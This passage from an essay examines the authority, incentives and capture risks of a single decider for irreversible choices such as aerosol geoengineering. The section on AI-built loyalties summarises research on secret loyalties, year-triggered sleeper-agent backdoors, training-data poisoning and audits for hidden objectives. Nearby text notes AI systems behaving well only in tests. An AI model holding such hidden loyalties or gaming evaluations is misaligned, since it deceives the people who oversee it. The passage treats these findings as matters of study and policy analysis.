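Even a well-chosen decider needs some claim to obedience. Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* describes the problem as how anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), is that an authority normally earns its position by serving the people it directs. They have a duty to obey if they would follow the reasons they already have for acting better by accepting its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

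This fits the aerosol case closely. Each nation already has reason to avoid harming everyone, and a decider who averages independent estimates misjudges a harmful project far less often than a nation judging alone. So a nation that cares about the outcome does better by obeying the decider.

Raz adds that a directive should replace the reasons it rests on, so someone who obeys it does not weigh it against their own opinion. In the aerosol case, the decider has already included each nation's estimate in the average, so a nation that then acted on its own estimate would count it twice. Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people may make exceptions when the authority has clearly gone wrong, but should not look for such errors in every case.

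On Raz's view, authority covers only the people and subjects for which obedience improves on independent judgement, so a nation that judged aerosol spraying better than the decider might not have to obey it. This is a problem because the nation most eager to spray will often think it is the exception. Raz can reply that coordination is one of the main services an authority provides, and that even a nation with excellent judgement has reason to support an arrangement that stops other nations from acting alone. Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Choosing one's friends is one such matter, and choosing humanity's aims may be another.

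Principals must also be able to tell whether the decider meets the test. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Forming such beliefs is harder here because the winning candidate will usually look better than it is (the optimizer's curse), and because few irreversible decisions have a record of similar ones.

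The political philosopher David Estlund objects to the inference that someone who knows best therefore has the right to decide. He calls this the expert/boss fallacy in a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he puts the objection as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best what a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

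Estlund argues that the justification for a ruler must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, which leaves out people whose objections are crazy or vicious, such as those who believe their own race should rule the others. Many mistaken views still count as qualified. If Catholic doctrine is true, atheists are wrong to reject it, but a government still can't use it to justify coercing them. Estlund doubts that qualified people could ever agree on who the political experts are. In choosing the aerosol decider, they might agree on who forecasts the climate well and still disagree about who judges risk well, or who correctly weighs a harvest lost in one country against a cooler summer in another.

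Estlund does think accuracy matters. A coin toss is fair, but few people would accept it as a way to make laws. His model is the jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because everyone qualified can see that the procedure tends to reach the right answer. The best procedure by this standard is the most accurate one that is generally acceptable, though others may be more accurate. So the principals might have to pass over the best judge for a somewhat worse one whose selection they can all defend.

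The economist Bryan Caplan replied in the same Cato Unbound exchange that "because I know best", if true, is a better reason to rule than "because there are more of us", and that general acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Caplan is right that the principle needs a boundary between qualified and disqualified views, and that much depends on who draws it. *Estlund on Epistocracy* objects more narrowly that Estlund's argument does not block every form of rule by experts. Even so, Raz's test has trouble without a requirement like Estlund's. The Stanford entry describes George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a weapons factory for them because he will do it badly. George serves his own aims better by following their orders, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Some of Raz's defenders answer that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept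 responsibility for its power.

### People who never agreed

The twenty nations can consent to their decider, but its decisions would also affect other countries that share the atmosphere and haven't consented. John Locke argued that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea. Hume's objection is even stronger here, since leaving the atmosphere is harder than leaving a country.

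Some philosophers argue that a state may rule without consent when a morally urgent end requires a common authority. Preventing a reckless aerosol launch that would harm everyone could be such an end. But this argument supports only as much power as the end requires, which might include forbidding aerosol launches but probably not choosing a permanent climate.

Estlund argues that people who were never asked to consent to an authority are still bound by it if refusing would have been wrong. In a place without courts, for example, it would be wrong to reject a sound jury system. A country might also be wrong to reject a fair and accurate procedure for preventing harmful launches. However, Estlund limits the argument to authority and does not apply it to coercion or other invasive acts. Telling a nation not to spray is an exercise of authority, although enforcing the order may take coercion.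 Cooling the air over a country that never agreed looks more like an invasive act. The argument therefore gives the decider a stronger right to forbid spraying than to approve it.

Raz's test is harder to apply to future people. The test is whether someone does better by obeying, but people born after an irreversible decision often have nothing to obey and just live with its results. If a ruling does require them to keep obeying, for instance by keeping them out of part of the galaxy, it has to pass the test again in each generation. If people in a thousand years judge such questions better than the decider did, the decider loses its authority over them, but they may be unable to change how the galaxy was divided.

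Estlund's test raises a different difficulty because nobody today knows which points of view will be qualified in the future. An assembly of Aristotle's contemporaries might have approved a plan that included slavery and found no objection among the views they took seriously. A decider can allow for this by ruling "not yet", which leaves the choice to later people who may know better. That ruling is easier to justify to them than a launch, unless waiting would itself close off the choice.

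## When the decider's aims differ from those it serves

In the example of the five nations, everyone wanted the same outcome and disagreed only about the facts. A real decider has aims of its own. It may worry more about drought than heat, or care about its own standing, and it usually knows more about the case than its principals, the parties that appointed it. The difficulty of getting such a delegate to serve its principals is called the *principal-agent problem*.

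Economists divide the problem into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is anything relevant that the decider knows and the principals don't, including what the decider wants. Hidden action means the principals see the result but not what the decider did to cause it. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) gives an example. When an economy stagnates, voters can't easily tell whether the officeholder mismanaged it or had bad luck. If harvests failed after a ruling on aerosols, the principals would likewise struggle to tell a careless study of rainfall from a careful one that turned out wrong.

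### Delegating or asking for advice

People who distrust an expert's aims could keep the decision and ask the expert only for advice. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much useful information a biased expert can give them. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking for advice with letting the expert decide.

Suppose the question is how much to cool the planet, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best amount for the principals is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the expert knows it. If the amount chosen is a, the principals lose (a − θ)². The expert prefers slightly more cooling, θ + b, where b is the expert's bias.

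If the principals delegate, the expert chooses θ + b and they lose b², which is 0.01 when the bias b is 0.1. If they decide with no information, their best choice is the middle of the scale, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Advice falls between the two. The expert can't credibly report θ exactly, because if the principals believed the report, the expert would gain by adding 0.1 to it. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the expert reports only which of several intervals contains θ. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, one below 0.3 and one above, and the principals choose the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who finds that θ is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, and so is indifferent between the two reports. The principals' average loss is 1/48 + b², or about 0.031.

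| Expert's bias | Expert decides | Expert decides, up to a ceiling | Best outcome with advice only | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In this example, delegation is better than advice whenever advice carries any information. Advice carries none once the bias, b, reaches 0.25. Delegation is worse than deciding without advice only when b² exceeds 1/12, meaning a bias above about 0.289, or 29% of the whole scale.

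Dessein's general result is that a principal should delegate unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. If the principals knew θ to within a range of 0.2, choosing the middle of that range would give an expected loss of only 0.003, while delegating to an expert with a bias of 0.1 would give a loss three times as large. Under squared loss, too much cooling is also as bad as too little. If too much were far worse, a smaller bias toward cooling would be enough to rule out an expert.

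Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict between the principal's aims and the expert's is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has reason to propose what the principal will accept, so the proposal reveals less about the facts. A ceiling fixed in advance works better here. The best ceiling is 1 − b, where b is the expert's bias, so an expert with a bias of 0.1 may choose any amount up to 0.9. With that ceiling, delegating is better than deciding with no information as long as the bias is below 0.5.

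All this assumes a decision with many possible settings. A launch is often a yes-or-no decision, and in that case advice can work as well as delegation. Suppose a project is worth θ − ½ to the principals and 0.1 more than that to the expert, who therefore recommends every project with θ above 0.4. The principals know that some recommended projects are slightly harmful, but the average one is still worth 0.2 to them, so they do best to follow every recommendation, which gives the same result as delegating. Their average gain across all projects, recommended or not, is 0.12, compared with 0.125 under an unbiased expert.

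Relying on an expert's advice instead of delegating the decision can fail. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that if principals ignore advice, the adviser has no reason to study the question, and if the adviser hasn't studied it, the principals are right to ignore the advice. Delegation avoids this problem. But Deimen and Szalay (2017) identify cases in which advice works better than delegation because the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with authority learns only what serves the expert, while one who has to persuade somebody else may gather information that is equally useful to both.

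These models also have a single principal, who can keep the decision by not delegating it. If twenty nations ask for advice and then act separately, they still face the unilateralist's curse, so delegation is more attractive to them than it appears in the table.

### A decider who differs on purpose

A difference in aims can also help those the decider serves. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does.

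A government may sincerely promise low inflation. But once employers and workers have set wages based on that promise, the government is tempted to break it, because unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment. Wage setters foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra employment.

In a simple version of the model, society's loss is π² + (y − 1)², where π is inflation and y is employment relative to normal, so society always wants employment to be one unit above normal. Employment equals normal plus any inflation that wage setters did not expect, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 that arrives after they fix wages. A banker with society's own aims produces average inflation of 1. One who puts 3.2 times as much weight on inflation as society does lowers it to 0.31, and society's average loss falls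 from 2.5 to 1.7. But this banker does less to offset the shocks, so the standard deviation of employment rises from 0.5 to 0.76. A banker who cared only about inflation would ignore the shocks, and the loss would rise to 2. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

Powers that have agreed to wait before settling space face a similar temptation. Each may intend to wait, but it will start preparing to launch if it expects the others to lose patience. A decider known to be more reluctant to launch than any of them would make those preparations less worthwhile, but it would also be slow to approve a launch once the facts favoured one.

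The principals might get the same benefit by giving different instructions to a decider who shares their aims. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* finds that if unemployment does not persist from one period to the next, a suitably low inflation target works better than Rogoff's conservative banker, because it removes the excess inflation without making employment more variable. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, reply that the banker can still be worth having when the temptation to inflate varies unpredictably and instructions can't cover every circumstance. Principals who want a cautious decider should probably write as much of the caution as they can into the mandate and rely on the decider's character for the rest.

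### Agents and trustees

Rogoff's banker would be useless if the government could tell the bank what to do. Referees in the 1980s objected that it always could, since a government can remove a bank's independence whenever it likes. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) recalls this objection and answers that independence creates enough friction to matter.

Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, distinguishes delegating to save effort from delegating to make a commitment credible. Building on this distinction, Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, separates agents from trustees. Principals who want to save effort look for an *agent*, who shares their views and carries out their wishes, but those who want to make a commitment credible do better to choose someone whose values visibly differ from their own, and then not interfere. Alter calls this independent delegate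 a *trustee*. Principals choose a trustee for its personal or professional reputation and authorise it to use its own judgement on behalf of a beneficiary other than themselves. Alter's main example is the international judge.

Principals can control an agent by threatening to dismiss it, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate. Alter argues that such threats work badly on trustees. The principals are usually a group and have to agree before carrying out a threat. A trustee with strong professional norms may accept the punishment rather than compromise its reputation, and the beneficiary may side with the trustee. The principals can influence a trustee when they appoint it, and afterwards they can argue their case, take disputes elsewhere or, in the last resort, abolish the office.

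A decider appointed by twenty rival nations has to be closer to a trustee than to an agent, because the nations would give an agent conflicting orders. Its natural beneficiaries also include countries that never appointed it and people not yet born. But misconduct is harder to recognise in a trustee. Acting against its principals' wishes is evidence of misconduct in an agent, whereas a trustee that displeases all twenty nations may be doing what they appointed it to do.

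Scholars dispute how independent trustees are in practice. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, test the agent model against appointments at the World Trade Organization, where states try to influence rulings through their choice of judges. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions that delegate powers to the European Commission and found, to his surprise, that legislators generally attached more constraints when they delegated for credibility than when they delegated for efficiency. The legislators apparently saw no contradiction in wanting independent judgement and limiting it in advance.

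### When there is no next time

Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls one person accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second has the power to punish or reward the first for how they do so. In the standard models of elections, voters punish or reward politicians with their votes.

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) describes an officeholder who can overspend public money and keep part of the excess. Voters set a limit and remove anyone who exceeds it. Suppose unlimited overspending brings the officeholder 100 per term, the salary is 20 more than the officeholder could earn elsewhere, and income next term is worth 80 per cent as much as income now. Losing the next term then costs 0.8 × (100 + 20) = 96. The officeholder will give up to 96 to keep the job, so voters can hold the takings down to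 about 4. But an officeholder who plans to retire after this term loses nothing by exceeding the limit and takes the full 100.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, observes that voters who expect officials to put in less effort in a known final term will not re-elect anyone to it. The term before that then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, so the problem can spread to earlier terms. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that elections continue with no fixed end.

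A decider appointed to make one irreversible decision is in its last term from the start. It has no later term to lose, so the 0.8 in Barro's calculation becomes zero and the threat of removal has no effect.

Other punishments may still work, just as the prospect of prison deters some people from murder, which can't be undone either. But a punishment deters the decider only if it expects someone to carry it out. In Ferejohn's model, voters can use only threats that they would want to carry out when the time came. Removing a bad officeholder normally meets this condition because the voters get a replacement. Principals gain nothing by punishing a decider after its only ruling, and they may be unable to do so if the ruling has made the decider or its allies much stronger. A court that routinely punishes would make the threat more believable, but only while it still has power over the decider.

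A good ruling therefore depends more on choosing a decider who would rule well without a threat, and on checks that operate before the ruling takes effect. Even the most encouraging result on selection depends on repetition. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models good politicians, who always make an effort, and opportunists, who prefer not to. If voters can't keep opportunists working all the time, in every equilibrium they eventually find a good politician and keep that person in office permanently. But the process involves letting opportunists hold office until their records reveal them. If an irreversible decision came up during one of those terms, finding a good successor later would not undo it.

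### A series of decisions, a reputation, or a bond

Some irreversible decisions come in a series. Dividing space might take thousands of irreversible rulings over centuries, with no single ruling settling the whole division. If a decider earns 10 per ruling and there is always a 90 per cent chance of another, it can expect to earn 90 more from future rulings. That outweighs a gain of 50 from one self-serving ruling, but not a gain of 1,000. A series thus protects the principals best when no single decision is much larger than the rest and nobody knows which will be the last.

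In *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, Gieczewski and Li corrected Ferejohn's solution and found that voters do best to set targets that become more lenient over time, because the promise of easier targets later draws more effort from the officeholder early on. If a decider's gravest ruling comes last, this schedule would apply the most lenient target to that ruling.

The principals could instead use small, reversible decisions as a trial. Suppose half the candidates are opportunists waiting for a large decision, and each has a 10 per cent chance of revealing this in any small one. Good candidates never behave in a way that looks opportunistic. If a candidate makes ten small decisions without revealing any opportunism, the chance that the candidate is good rises from 50 to 74 per cent. If opportunists are more careful and reveal themselves only 1 per cent of the time, it rises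 to just 53 per cent. Opportunists have good reason to be careful, and the same doubt applies to an AI system that behaves well in tests.

Concern for reputation can also outlast a term of office. Ferejohn suggests thinking of the competitors for office as political parties, which last indefinitely and can discipline members who are about to leave. An institution with a long future has a similar reason to restrain a decider who is about to retire. But reputation helps only if people can judge the ruling, which is hard when information is hidden. Concern for reputation can also make rulings worse, since an arbitrator who wants repeat business from both parties may move an award towards what they will accept and away from what the arbitrator thinks is right.

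A more direct remedy is to hold something the decider would hate to lose. Barro and Ferejohn cite a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, under which officials forfeit a pension or a posted bond if they misbehave in their last term. The bond must exceed the gain from misconduct divided by the chance of proving it. If misconduct would bring the decider 100 and the principals could prove it one time in five, the bond must exceed 500. When the prize is a share of the galaxy, there may be no bond large enough, and the evidence may arrive long after the decider has collected its pension. A bond is more useful against misconduct that is discovered quickly, such as accepting a payment or concealing a study.

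### What the mandate leaves out

The decider's aims matter mainly because the principals can't write down the right ruling for every possible case, and whoever fills the gaps makes part of the decision. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract*. Suppose the nations' mandate covers sulphate aerosols, and ten years later someone proposes cooling the planet with mirrors in orbit. The mandate might also require the decider to protect harvests but not specify what to do when the same ruling saves one country's harvest and ruins another's.

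Monetary policy shows how even expert rules can become outdated. Milton Friedman wanted the United States constitution to require a fixed rate of growth in the money supply. Rogoff argues that this would have been a mistake, because Friedman did not foresee changes in payment systems that made the demand for money very unstable. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a more flexible formula that assumed a normal interest rate of 4 per cent, which Rogoff considers too high for present conditions. Both men understood their subject as well as anyone, yet their rules became outdated within decades, whereas a mandate to divide space might have to last for millennia.

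More discretion helps the decider respond to events nobody foresaw, but also gives it more room to pursue its own aims. Rogoff calls this a trade-off between flexibility and commitment. An escape clause, which suspends the rule after a large enough shock, is a compromise between the two. Someone has to judge when a shock is large enough. Rogoff thinks central banks were too slow to use such a clause in the 2008 financial crisis, and that the delay made the recession deeper and longer. If the decider itself judges when the clause applies, it gains some control over its own mandate.

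When the mandate doesn't cover a case, an agent would ask what the principals would have wanted, while a trustee would ask what its own judgement and professional standards recommend for the beneficiary. These questions can lead to opposite rulings on the orbiting mirrors, so the mandate should at least specify which one the decider is to ask. The principals could also let the decider refuse an irreversible step in such cases, but not approve one without their agreement. This rule would prevent a decider with unusual aims from using the gap to launch something, but it would also prevent a well-meaning one from approving an urgent defence against a danger that nobody had thought to mention, unless the principals could agree in time.

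## Capture by outsiders, and failure with no second decider

A decider who starts with the right aims can still come to serve one party or an outside interest instead of all its principals. Political scientists call this *capture*. The economist George Stigler popularized the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. A legislature can overrule a captured regulator, but no one could undo an irreversible decision, so capturing the decider would be far more valuable.

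The simplest way for outsiders to capture the decider is to get a sympathetic candidate appointed. They then do not have to bribe or threaten anyone, and the candidate may sincerely believe in the rulings they want. Outsiders can also gain influence through funding, though more slowly. A decider needs staff, laboratories and inspectors, and a nation that pays a fifth of the bill can disrupt their work by paying late.

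Control over information is harder to notice. Suppose a sponsor wants permission to spray aerosols, commissions five independent studies and passes on only the most favourable one. A decider who takes that study at face value will approve a harmful project 58 per cent of the time. This is the same rate as when any of five nations could act alone, so the sponsor has recreated the unilateralist's curse. Requiring sponsors to register every study before starting it would help, because the decider could then ask for the other four.

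Outsiders can coerce the decider by threatening anything the decider could lose. Even a bond posted against misconduct gives whoever rules on its forfeiture leverage over the decider. A panel is harder to threaten than a single person, especially if its members vote in secret.

### What capture is worth

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) that shows how much rivals might spend on capture. Suppose control of the decider is worth V to each of two rivals, who spend x and y trying to get it. Each rival's chance of success equals its share of the total spending. The first rival's expected gain is

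V · x/(x + y) − x

A rival gains by spending more until V · y/(x + y)² = 1. Equal rivals spend the same amount, so y = x and V/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends a quarter of the prize, x = V/4. Together they spend half of it, and each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent almost nothing.

If the value of the prize doubles, so does the total spending. Spending also rises with the number of rivals, from 80 per cent of the prize's value with five equal rivals to 95 per cent with twenty. If one of two rivals values control at 200 and the other at 100, they spend about 44 and 22, and the first wins two times in three. The contest therefore favours whoever wants control most, although wanting control is a poor reason to be given it.

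In this model somebody always captures the decider unless we add safeguards, which we can count as r units of spending by someone who wants the decider to stay independent. With a prize V of 100 and safeguards worth 25, each rival spends about 22, and the decider stays independent 37 per cent of the time. If the prize rises to 10,000 with the same safeguards, the decider stays independent only 0.5 per cent of the time. The rivals spend nothing only when r is at least as large as V. Safeguards that protect a fisheries regulator may therefore do almost nothing to protect a body that divides up outer space.

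The model leaves out the rivals' incentive to watch for and expose each other's bribes, which helps the principals. Each rival has this incentive because it would rather have an honest decider than one the other controls. But it can expose only the bribes it can detect.

### Loyalties built into an AI

The people who build an AI decider could also capture it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* of *secret loyalties*, where an AI system appears to serve its official purpose but actually works for a particular person or small group. Corrupting a human institution requires winning over many people, any of whom may talk, whereas every copy of a model can have the same loyalty from the start. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could also pass the loyalty on without further human help.

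Researchers have tested parts of how an outsider could capture an AI decider. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 study of poisoned training data, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from making them loyal to a person.

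The results on detection are more encouraging, provided investigators can examine more than the model's answers. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A government that had to accept a rival's AI as decider and could only question it would be in the fourth team's position.

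Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers having the United States and China jointly build a military force strong enough to enforce a treaty between them, with AI systems in charge of it. Such a force has never been feasible with human commanders, because capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". Under the article's solution, the two powers would design the AI systems' motivations together, and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

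This answer is partly convincing. An AI system has no family for outsiders to threaten and no bank account for bribes. If both powers built the system together, much of the danger would also shift to the construction period, and they could guard a few years of construction more closely than centuries of operation.

But the two powers will probably not be equally good at checking. If one is a year ahead in AI, it may be able to hide a loyalty that the other's auditors can't find, and the weaker power will know this. The contest model suggests that spending on capture would also shift to the building period, when both powers have engineers inside the project. The article itself expresses doubt that a power could verify a system its rival had built to enforce the rival's own promises. Joint building makes verification easier only if both sides understand the system. The article also acknowledges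 that leaders may find such mechanisms too strange or untested to rely on. The case for a tamper-proof enforcer currently rests on methods that nobody has tried against an opponent with this much to gain.

### The removal of José Bustani

The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. In 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, due to run until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid about 22 per cent of the organisation's budget, demanded that he step down.

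American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for war. The United States failed to get the executive council to pass a vote of no confidence in him, and then obtained a special conference of all member states. In April 2002 the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him.

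Bustani appealed to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that the member states had dismissed him unlawfully, and awarded him lost pay and €50,000 in damages. The ruling did not settle why the United States wanted him removed.

Bustani did not return to the post, which a successor had held for about a year by then. Legal protection gave him compensation, but it did not keep an independent official in office while the important decisions were being made. A fixed term would protect a decider better if a challenge suspended the dismissal until a court ruled, although that would also keep a bad decider in office longer.

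### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement. Rama promised Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The National Agency for the Information Society, which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, had first developed Diella as a chatbot for the government's services website.

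Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that three months later anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. The prosecutors allege that officials let a criminal group decide in advance who would win the agency's contracts. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that 19 tenders are under investigation, with a combined maximum value of about €59 million. The alleged methods include threats and violence against competitors. In one case, prosecutors say, members of the group held a businessman against his will to make him drop a challenge to a tender.

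None of this has been proved in court. In mid-August 2026 the prosecutors had not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for. Police arrested the last fugitive in the case at the end of August. Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported that by early October the High Court had replaced the former director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. She remained under investigation. *Dosja Agasi-Hyseni/ SPAK* (2026) describes new suspicions that prosecutors set out in November about one suspect's contacts abroad.

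There is also no evidence that anyone corrupted Diella. IntelliNews notes that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. Diella may not have decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as technically still a chatbot and quotes an IT expert who knows of no public evidence that it makes decisions by itself.

The case is therefore weak evidence about AI deciders, but it does show that Rama's promise left out the people who choose the software's training data, maintain it and supply the documents it reads. Outsiders could influence these people even if nobody can bribe the software. If the accusations are true, a criminal group had influence over the heads of the agency that did this work.

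Opposition lawmakers also challenged the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in October 2026, but said that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court treated Diella as a structure under the prime minister's own responsibility, according to Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026). Rama is therefore legally answerable for Diella's work.

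### How errors add up

Even a decider that nobody has captured will make mistakes. If its rulings are final, it is what engineers call a *single point of failure*, a part with no backup whose breakdown brings down the whole system.

If it wrongly approves a harmful proposal with probability e, the chance of at least one disaster over n harmful proposals is

1 − (1 − e)^n

The decider who averages five estimates wrongly approves 1.3 per cent of harmful proposals, and so has a 23 per cent chance of approving at least one in twenty. The decider who consults nobody wrongly approves 16 per cent, which raises the chance to 97 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent, the decider would have to approve fewer than about one in 2,000 harmful proposals. If there were a thousand such proposals, which is possible if the job is to divide up space, the limit would be about one in 100,000.

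This assumes that mistakes are independent, but a hidden loyalty or a flawed climate model would affect every ruling. Suppose the decider has a 1.3 per cent chance of having a flaw that makes it approve everything, and is otherwise never wrong. The expected number of disasters is still 0.26, but there is a 98.7 per cent chance of none and a 1.3 per cent chance of twenty. If a single disaster would end civilisation, this is much better than independent mistakes. If each disaster would ruin one region, the principals may prefer independent mistakes, which would almost certainly spare most regions.

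A second decider would greatly reduce the risk from independent mistakes. If another body with the same 1.3 per cent error rate had to confirm every launch, and its errors were independent of the first body's, both would approve a harmful proposal about once in 6,000 cases. Across twenty proposals, the chance of a disaster would fall from 23 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. But the two bodies together would refuse 2.6 per cent of good projects instead of 1.3 per cent.

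### How much depends on one leader

Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations* (1991) that centralised systems perform more variably. When a few people make the decisions, everyone's results depend on how able those few are. With many separate decision-makers, the good and bad ones partly offset each other. For example, if twenty nations set farm policy independently and the quality of each policy has a standard deviation of 1, their average quality has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If one person sets farm policy for all twenty, the standard deviation of the average is 1.

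The offsetting works for farm policy because one nation's mistake mostly stays within its borders, which is not true of aerosols. The argument is therefore a reason to keep a decider's mandate narrow and exclude matters where a nation's mistakes mostly harm only itself.

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) measured how much individual national leaders affect economic growth, using 57 cases since the Second World War in which a leader died in office from illness or an accident. They tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally does from one period to the next. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Other changes of leader often happen because the economy is doing badly or well, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading.

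Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which would make a country 16 per cent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest under autocrats, particularly those with few constraints on their power, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

The study measured how much leaders differ, so it does not imply that autocrats are worse on average. An unconstrained decider could be unusually good or bad.

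Death, illness or sabotage can also leave the principals without a ruling. The mandate needs a default for that case, and either obvious choice gives someone a reason to attack the decider. If silence means no, a party that wants to block a project can do so by disabling the decider. If silence leaves every nation free to act, a party that wants to launch a project has the same incentive, and the unilateralist's curse returns. Naming a successor makes both attacks less useful, if the attacker can't disable the successor too.

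### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

The United States has long given one person the final say over an irreversible act. Only the president can order the use of its nuclear weapons, and the order doesn't require the agreement of Congress, the secretary of defense, or anyone else.

A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, known as the football, that contains the strike options. The president carries a card with identification codes, known as the biscuit. The president would normally consult advisers before ordering a strike, but is not required to. The president would then give the order to a military command centre, where an officer reads out a challenge code and the president answers from the card. This confirms the caller's identity but does not assess whether the order is wise. The centre then sends the crews a short coded message with the war plan, the launch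 time and the codes to unlock the weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order, and submarine-based missiles after about fifteen.

Below the president, at least two people have to act together at the critical steps of a nuclear launch. This protects against a launch the president never ordered, but not against a bad order from the president. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to judge whether an order was illegal.

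After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Truman reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself, which kept it in civilian hands. Speed later became another reason to let the president decide alone. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take less than half that time. Once the military had detected and assessed an attack, a president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before they were hit might have ten minutes or less to decide. If a second person had to consent, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or cutting off either one.

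To guard against the opposite danger, that the president might die before giving an order, Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This reduced the risk of failing to respond but increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. During Nixon's last weeks in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind and, by his own later account, told military leaders to check with him before carrying out an unusual order. This improvised requirement for a second person's consent had no clear basis in law and depended on the officers' cooperation.

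Most proposals for reform would require a second party's consent only where there is time to get it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016 would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. *The President and the Bomb* (Betts and Waxman, 2018) proposes a faster check, under which the secretary of defense would have to certify that an order for a first strike was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal, before it could be carried out. Opponents reply that such rules could make American threats less credible, including threats meant to protect allies. That is a real drawback, but haste is also hardest to justify in a first strike.

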